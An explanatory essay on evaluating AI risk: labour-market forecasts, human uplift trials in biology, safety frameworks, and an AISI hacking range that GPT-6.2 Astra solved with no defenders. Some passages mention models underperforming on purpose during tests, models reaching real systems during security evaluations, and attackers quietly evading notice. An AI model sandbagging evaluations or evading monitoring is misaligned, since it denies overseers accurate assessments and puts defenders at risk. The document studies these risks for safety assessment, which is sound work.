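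Another approach is to ask experts directly. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. These forecasts concern different quantities over different periods, so even perfect data could not show which was more accurate.

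Structured forecasting fixes the question in advance. A panel might estimate the chance that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, as measured by ADP, will fall by another 5% by the end of 2027. To estimate the effect of releasing a model, the panel answers twice, once assuming the company releases it and once assuming it does not. If the answers are 33% and 30%, the panel forecasts that the release would raise the chance of that fall by three percentage points. Researchers have applied similar methods to disease outbreaks.

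Only one of the two forecasts can be checked, because the company either releases the model or doesn't. The panel's record on other questions shows whether its members are generally well calibrated, but a record on ordinary economic questions is weak support for a forecast about a technology with new abilities.

### Separating one model from the others

Most of these methods measure chatbots as a group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use conversations with Claude to separate replacement from assistance, but they treat those conversations as a guide to AI use in general, so the pattern they found does not show that Claude caused the decline.

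The combined effect of several AI models can be divided among them by usage. If chatbots remove 10,000 junior jobs and one company's model does 40% of the relevant work, its share is 4,000 jobs. But if the company withdrew the model and 90% of its customers moved to an equally good rival, only 400 jobs would come back. The 4,000 figure makes sense for sharing out the cost of retraining, but a regulator deciding whether to block that one model needs the 400 figure. Every company could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, even if withdrawing all of them would restore 10,000 jobs.

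If rivals match a new model within three months, its release may mostly bring the effects forward by three months. Releasing a model that rivals can't match, or making one free to download, could have a much larger effect of its own.

Researchers can estimate the second figure when something changes access to one model but not the others. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 did this, and a company could do it by releasing a model in randomly chosen regions first. Comparing the regions would show what the model adds to the rivals already available there, although a delay of a few weeks is too short to affect hiring much. It is easier to test whether models make people's writing more alike. Researchers could give one group of writers model A, another model B, and a third a mixture of the two. If the mixed group's stories were no more varied than those of the other groups, the two models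 would be making stories alike in the same way, and having more companies in the market would not fix the problem.

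## Trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology

Nobody wants to learn from an epidemic whether AI helped someone start it, so researchers test whether AI brings people closer to the abilities an attacker would need. These tests use written plans that are never carried out, exam questions and harmless laboratory work. Tests with people have gone further for biology than for any other catastrophic risk.

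### Plans on paper

Two studies from early 2024 dealt only with planning. In one, RAND, an American policy research institute, asked small teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using one of two chatbots. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one chatbot did slightly better than teams without AI, and teams with the other did slightly worse. The chatbots had their normal safeguards, and their refusals hindered some teams.

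OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students with some training in biology, and gave half of each group GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the biologists' answers about creating a biological threat were 0.88 points more accurate with GPT-4, and the students' answers were 0.25 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Neither study had participants do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues point out that most public studies with people have tested how well they find information and write protocols. The few that tested hands-on work were short or had ten participants or fewer.

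### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, benchmarks could no longer rule out that AI could help people with dangerous biology. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, says it was still unclear whether AI could help a novice do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

He and Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested this between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

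Participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, and received no instruction except safety training. The trial used a harmless virus, and the team designed the tasks so that they did not form a single project. Scientists judged each sample against fixed criteria without knowing which group it came from. The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks.

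The internet group could read online forums but not post on them, and the team blocked AI tools and messaging apps on the computers it supplied. Four of the 76 admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
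| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents four people with AI and five without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The AI group's advantage was clearest in growing cells, where people with AI succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI grew the cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without it (p = 0.025). This is fairly weak evidence, because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of the tasks and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about one in ten.

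The AI group also got further on tasks it did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But people with AI thought it was less helpful in the last week than in the second week, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

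### Why the trial could easily miss a doubling

The team had planned for a much larger effect. Based on pilot work, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Detecting that gap takes about 66 people per group by the standard sample-size formula for two proportions, or about 75 by the team's calculation, which used a one-sided test and a 90% chance of detecting the gap.

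The true rates were far lower. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, more than four times the 76 per group who took part. With 76, the trial could reliably detect an effect only if AI raised the rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a large reduction with AI to a rate about 2.6 times as high. The trial therefore did not rule out the effect the team had planned for, a rate about 2.15 times as high. A completion rate near 40% with AI does not fit the data, but this is largely because the team had overestimated how many beginners would succeed without AI.

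Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that uses results on each task to improve the estimates for the others and accounts for differences in participants' ability. They estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it may have had no effect or even lowered the chance of success. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it carries less weight than the main outcome.

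A ratio of 1.42 per task could mean a larger effect over a whole project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.9 times as high (1.42³). The pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, partly because the AI group did no better at assembling DNA. A small improvement in a model at its weakest step could therefore make a large difference to the whole project.

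Larger trials are affordable. Righetti puts the cost of this trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing a second model with people already recruited adds little to it. He says the main obstacle is finding skilled staff, since four people spent more than a year on the trial.

### What forecasters expected

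In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before it was known.

| Median forecast of the share completing the core tasks | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
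| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, mostly because they greatly overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. But they predicted the smallest proportional benefit from AI, an increase in success of about a third, which is close to the pooled estimate of a 1.32 ratio. The superforecasters expected success to double. With only 17 virologists, the match may be luck, but it suggests that someone can misjudge how hard a task is and still be roughly right about how much AI helps with it.

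Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and answered again, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

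The forecasters then considered hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. For a result in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a five-fold uplift, their median estimate of the annual outbreak risk was 0.7%. An increase from 0.3% to 0.7% would add a one-in-250 chance of an outbreak in a given year.

This is the only published attempt among these trials to convert laboratory uplift into a risk of disaster, and it consists of forecasters' opinions. Before the result was known, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The figure also includes laboratory accidents unrelated to AI. Forecasters who imagine a strong result in 2026 may also be imagining a world where AI is more powerful in other ways, so the increase can't all be attributed to novices' skill. I trust the direction of the link between laboratory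 uplift and disaster risk more than its size.

The forecasters did not expect a repeat trial to find much soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### Questions answered on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices answered questions and wrote code instead of handling cells. Participants could use several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across eight sets of biology problems, their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and more than 17% with AI.

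Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The share of correct answers only slightly more than tripled.

The study had far fewer participants than its number of questions suggests. Ten people without a science background took the written tests over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one long task each. Some participants were novices in biology but not in AI, because they had worked on testing or prompting language models.

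Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts could not use AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The models alone usually scored higher than novices with AI. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49%, compared with 33% for experts and 25% for novices with AI.

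The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found the test's questions online, which may explain some of the difference.

The AI group lost its advantage on one long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. People with AI scored 53%, compared with 58% for those without it. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because participants only had to understand the paper, not find it. If so, a good part of AI's value to a novice lies in finding the right source. But the result is hard to interpret because the team accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

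About 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past its safeguards, even though the questions concerned knowledge that could be misused.

### Trained biologists and a small pilot

Anthropic reports its own planning trials in its system cards. The early trials tested novices, and Zhang and colleagues put their samples at about eight to ten people. Later ones tested biologists with PhD-level training. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet on a written task about reconstructing a virus. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 participants, in which those with AI earned 64% of the available marks on a plan for a catastrophic scenario and those without it earned 37%. The difference was statistically significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully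 workable.

These are a company's tests of its own products, and they measure plans rather than lab results. They still matter because OpenAI found only a small and uncertain gain when it gave GPT-4 to PhD biologists in 2024. The tasks and scoring differ too much between the tests to say how fast the benefit has grown.

The closest precedent for the eight-week trial was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of those without it.

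If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. An expert also stepped in when anyone got stuck, so the successes don't show what people could have done alone. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but its account of who succeeded adds up to two.

The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. An earlier version of the study used a ChatGPT that could take in video and speech, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-only o1 model did not have this problem, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

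### Wrong advice

Until late 2026, the most common explanation for the gap between results on screen and results in the laboratory was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has weakened that explanation. It reanalysed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the eight-week trial.

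They concentrated on the DNA task. Participants first had to decide which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, which takes no manual skill. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis judged that 56 of them had chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested the right pieces along with others, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from all 56.

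Even a 41% success rate may be too optimistic for the whole group, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. But it still gives a rough idea of what better advice could have done. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group.

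Perfect advice on DNA alone would have had a smaller effect on the whole sequence. Completing the core tasks requires producing the virus, which only 18% of the AI group did, so the group's completion rate could not have risen above 18%. That would still have been well above the internet group's 6.6%.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle poorly written prompts much better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift than the original did, and the forecasters' 7% for 2026 may be too low. However, the finding is about the models' advice, and researchers still have to measure what novices achieve with it (their realized capability).

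### How much each explanation accounts for

Hands-on skill still seems to matter. Seventeen of the 29 people who had the right pieces and method failed anyway, and most people failed to produce the virus even though the team supplied the materials. YouTube was the favourite resource in both groups, which also suggests that beginners needed to see techniques done.

Some of these skills may be easier to acquire than people assume. More than half of the internet group grew cells, although experts had thought people learn this mainly from a mentor. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak defence. They estimate that people can learn many of the relevant skills in days and become competent within weeks (quoted in Turner, 2026, *October 2026 links*), but add that this would not immediately equip anyone to develop a weapon.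 The trial's results fit their view for growing cells but not for producing the virus, though eight weeks may have been too short to test it.

Machines could eventually take over some of the manual lab work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments on DNA and RNA. People built it, prepared its supplies and dealt with equipment failures. Turner notes that its developers did not show that novices could use it for dangerous work.

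It is harder to tell whether participants used the models poorly or the models gave poor advice. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have got them better help, and some people barely used the models. Participants who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not detectably better at growing cells. But this comparison is imprecise, and struggling participants may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit. The screen-based study gives stronger evidence of poor use, since the models alone often beat the novices who were using them.

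The two problems also make each other worse. An expert who asks a vague question can spot a bad answer and ask again, but a novice may spend a week following it. A model that handles vague questions well makes both problems matter less, so the improvement Rodriguez and colleagues report could help beginners more than it helps experts.

The remaining objection is that the trial tested the wrong people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence scientist carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Trained scientists would probably get useful help from a model well before beginners would, because they can ask precise questions and recognise mistakes.

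Novices are also worth studying because they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, probably none of them among its few hundred thousand biologists with PhDs. Novices could then pose more danger overall than experts, even if each novice had a much smaller chance of success, though a trained attacker could do more damage.

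Anthropic's trials suggest that AI already helps trained people write better plans, but nobody seems to have published a trial of whether it helps them in the lab. Righetti expects such trials to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for a standard task.

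## Why catastrophic-risk assessment centres on the model, and the case for widening it

Trials like the eight-week biology study are rare, and companies do not wait for them. To decide whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI escaping human control, a company looks mainly at what its own testers can get the model to do.

### What the rules ask companies to measure

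Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which name the dangerous abilities they look for and the precautions they will take if they find them. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Anthropic's first version, in 2023, defined levels of capability and the precautions each required. The company committed to pausing if it could not put those precautions in place before a model reached the next level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also covers what Risk Reports should contain and how outsiders review them.

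OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's ability to improve AI. According to a commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold in biology needs tighter security and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had not yet specified a response for Critical, the threshold above High. The framework does not describe in detail the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

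Some thresholds do mention people. As Vaccaro and colleagues note, OpenAI promises to track whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic whether it would "significantly help" someone deploy such weapons. Answering either question directly requires comparing people with and without the model. The companies have made such comparisons with different tasks and scoring rules, and often with small samples. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a capable assistant. Asking the researchers would not reliably show whether a model had reached it, since programmers in METR's study misjudged whether AI had sped them up.

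Catastrophic-risk assessment mostly leaves out effects on society. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society has to provide much of the response to persuasion, but does not think this excuses OpenAI from measuring it. The old Critical threshold required content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. No experiment has come close to that, so dropping the category changed little in practice. Without it, though, the framework would not register a one-point shift across a whole electorate.

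The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes more account of a model's surroundings. It singles out four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. It lists human uplift studies as one suitable method, alongside question sets, red-teaming and simulations, so a developer can comply without running an uplift study. But developers must also gather evidence from outside the model (such as past incidents and expert opinion), estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and keep monitoring after release. The code lists the number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders among the things that can raise a risk.

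### Why evaluators test the model alone

Real attackers will not volunteer for a study, and a student paid by the hour is unlike a terrorist who may work for years and break the law to get materials. Ordinary trials estimate the average benefit for typical users, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that safety depends on the greatest benefit for a determined one. Researchers also cannot ask participants to do the dangerous task itself. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a harmless substitute only if it explained more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks (an R² above 0.25). That could still leave almost three-quarters unexplained, and no one can check the substitute against the dangerous task. Capability tests avoid the problem of unrepresentative participants, but they also rely on substitute tasks.

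Testing the model at its best can also help to rule out a danger for all users. If a model fails after skilled testers have given it good prompts, suitable tools and many attempts, a beginner is unlikely to get the answer out of it. Companies relied on this reasoning while AI did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. However, a high score cannot show how much of the model's ability a user would obtain, and METR notes that AI now beats experts on most of these benchmarks.

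The upper bound also holds only if the testers found the model's best performance. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a model may underperform on purpose during a test. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated company networks, its performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and AISI expected further gains beyond that. A person working with a model can also sometimes outperform the model alone, so the model's score is not always an upper bound for the two together.

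Timing is the most practical reason to centre assessment on the model. Companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and release. The biology trial took over a year, because the team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants before the laboratory work began. Cost is a weaker reason, since the trial cost $1.9 million and a leading benchmark can cost more. Testers can reuse a benchmark, but models now beat most of them within months, which reduces the saving.

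Results can be dangerous to publish, because a full account of where beginners got stuck, and which advice got them past it, would be useful to an attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a confidential register, which would also have independent reviewers check such studies before data collection starts. Detailed tests of a model's weapons capabilities raise the same problem, so the danger is a reason to control publication more than a reason to leave people out of assessments.

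Some scenarios have no user to study. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. A trial with novices would never have revealed this. But in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so even without a user, the outcome also depended on how well people had protected those systems.

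### Risk as a product of four numbers

The case for widening the assessment is easiest to see as a multiplication:

Expected harm per year = N × a × s × h

N is the number of people or groups who want to do harm and can get the model, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, s is the share of attempts that succeed with the model's help, and h is the average harm of a success, given the defences it meets. The invented figures below describe one model that helps criminals extort money from companies by locking their files. In every row, 5% of attempts succeed.

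| Situation | Attackers (N) | Attempts each (a) | Success (s) | Harm per success (h) | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by its developer; victims have backups | 20 | 2 | 5% | $1 million | $2 million |
| Hosted by its developer; victims have no backups | 20 | 2 | 5% | $10 million | $20 million |
| Free to download; victims have backups | 500 | 8 | 5% | $1 million | $200 million |
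| Free to download; victims have no backups | 500 | 8 | 5% | $10 million | $2 billion |

A capability test would give the model the same score in all four rows, even though the expected harm varies a thousandfold. Doubling the success rate would double the expected harm in any row, while making the model free to download multiplies it by 100.

Even an uplift trial measures only part of this. If AI raises the success rate from 4% to 5%, a trial would measure a ratio of 1.25. But if AI also makes attacks so cheap that each criminal tries eight times a year instead of twice, successes per criminal rise from 0.08 to 0.4 a year, a fivefold increase.

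Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes something similar. It saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Attacks may not have risen overall, since some criminals may just have changed tools. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* had reported that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws.

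The number of attackers with access to a model's capabilities can also jump while the model stays the same. In 2025, models that anyone could download were six to ten months behind the best ones at hacking. AISI has since found a narrower gap, but warns that this does not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent advances. An assessment at release describes the period when the developer controls access, which may end within months when a comparable model can be downloaded.

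The strongest objection to this formula is that it multiplies guesses. If each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 (10^√4). The forecasters who used the biology trial to estimate a yearly risk of disaster differed by even more. A company could also make a dangerous model's risk look acceptable by assuming very few attackers, which would be harder under a rule that requires specific safeguards once a model has a given capability. The four numbers also affect each other, since a more capable model attracts more attackers, who choose the worst-defended targets.

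These are good reasons to keep capability thresholds as the trigger for precautions, but weaker reasons to ignore the other numbers, because many decisions compare options that share the same uncertainty, which then cancels. A company deciding whether to publish a model's parameters, for example, needs to know roughly how many more attackers would get the model and how many more attempts they would make. In the table, publishing leads to 100 times as many attempts, whether each success costs $1 million or $10 million. But where one success could kill millions, no plausible estimate of N makes the ability tolerable, and the model-centred rule is right.

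### A perfect score with nobody defending

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports the results of its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the attacker to find, but AISI planted none in this one. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login. The model's only instruction was to gain control of the research division's computers by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

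*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking 42.6 hours and costing $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The GPT-6.2 Astra result is strong evidence about the model's performance on this network, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached its Critical threshold.

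AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, in four days from 10 to 13 November, which was too short for any trial with people. A good capability test is also slow to prepare. This one took five months to build, and the models beat it the first time AISI tried them.

The test leaves most of the formula unresolved. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats. The models ran without the safeguards that public users would meet, which affects how many attackers could use them. The network was small, used no cloud services and had no real users. A mistake in its router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Most importantly, the machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI was there to respond to an attack.

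At $168 a run, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for 59 attempts, but may not get to finish a run if somebody notices them.

A test without defenders cannot show how much an organisation's response to an attack can matter. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked two organisations at the same time, using the same methods and with real staff on duty. At a water company, staff isolated the three affected workstations in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, and the attackers could continue only under an agreed assumption that they were already inside. At a government services body, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones, nobody responded, and the attackers read the security team's own email. The attackers took control of the main Windows network in both places,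 so a quick response did not keep them out altogether.

We can calculate what this could mean for the AISI result by assuming, for simplicity, that defenders have the same chance of noticing the attack each hour and stop it as soon as they do.

| Chance of discovery per hour (invented) | GPT-6.2 Astra finishes a 15.4-hour attack | GPT-6 Astra finishes a 42.6-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, as in the test | 100% | 100% |
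| 1% | 86% | 65% |
| 10% | 20% | 1% |

Both models succeeded every time on the range, but against alert defenders the faster one would be about 18 times as likely to succeed. A model that knew someone was watching might also work more quietly, or give up and try another company, and only a test with defenders would show which.

The NCSC did not need that information to tell organisations to reassess their resilience at once. The advice was sensible on a capability result alone, because checking whether anyone responds to security alerts takes little effort and is useful even if the models turn out to be easy to detect.

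### Whether trials with people reassure too much

Righetti raises a serious objection to relying on such trials. A trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it, and many participants may learn slowly. Other companies may need months to build tools that make the model more useful. A weak result in August could therefore understate how much the same model will help people the following spring, and wrongly reassure a government.

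There is little sign so far that practice closes the gap, either among METR's programmers or in the biology trial, but neither study followed people long enough to rule out slower learning. The clearer danger is that the next model will require less skill to use, since newer models handle badly written questions better. A trial result should therefore be treated as evidence only about the generation of models tested.

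Trials can also overstate the danger. The biology team supplied the materials, ran a working laboratory, trained everyone to use AI and switched off the safety classifiers. A real beginner would have none of that help. Righetti says nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the danger overall.

Testing the model alone on the same tasks shows how easily a reassuring result could change. If people with AI score 10 out of 100 and the AI alone scores 12, users have little room to improve by using the AI better. If the AI alone scores 60, a low score for the users means only that they have not yet learned to get the answers out of it. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend varying the factors that might improve users' results, including training, purpose-built tools, computing power and repeated practice. Finding that people do no better than the control group after a month of practice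 and with a specialised tool would be much more reassuring than finding the same for beginners in their first week.

### Ways to widen the assessment

Righetti suggests running two large trials a year. At the price of the biology trial, they would together cost $3.8 million, which AI companies could share. A model released just after one trial began would have to wait for the next, so its results might take about eight months. Righetti thinks a few months at a somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a model that its developer hosts, if misuse is unlikely. When governments need constant evidence, he suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting participants and gives them each new model as it appears.

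**Forecasts between trials.** To forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, Vaccaro and colleagues would use a formula fitted to earlier trials:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is its weight, estimated from past trials. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the forecast crossed a limit. By a common rule of thumb, fitting three weights requires about 30 results, and collecting them would take 15 years at two trials a year with one model each. Testing five models in each trial would cut this to three years, as long as every model had enough participants. The method also fails once all the models score near the top of a benchmark, because the scores no longer separate them.

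Trials with trained scientists should give an earlier warning than trials with beginners, but experts differ so much that it is hard to form comparable groups. One solution is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. A trial with separate groups needs about 126 people to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with the usual 80% power. The paired design needs about 19 if experts' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7. The paired design works only if the tasks are equally hard and what an expert learns from the AI on one task does not help with the other.

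AISI could compare runs on its range with and without a security team defending it. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would last about 185 hours. Three staff watching throughout at $100 an hour each would cost roughly $55,000, about 3% of the price of the biology trial. A realistic test would mix harmless alerts with real ones and not tell defenders when an attack would start. It would also need several teams, including mediocre ones, since the two organisations in the American exercise responded so differently. Some teams could use AI within the limits real organisations set, because an NCSC official warns that defenders can't yet use it as freely as attackers can.

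A shortage of skilled staff limits the four proposals more than money does. To ease it, Righetti wants dedicated teams that move from one trial to the next. Defender tests would draw mostly on security professionals, so they could go ahead without taking staff from the biology work. They look like the quickest of the four to carry out.

None of this helps if a company starts building safeguards only after a trial has found a problem. Righetti points out that recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took months to develop. He wants companies to build filters early, while there is time to measure how often they block legitimate scientists, and to decide in advance which results would require safeguards. The biology trial makes that decision easier because it showed that about 7% of beginners completed the core tasks without AI. A company could commit, for example, to turning on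 its strictest filters if AI raised that figure by 15 percentage points in a later trial.
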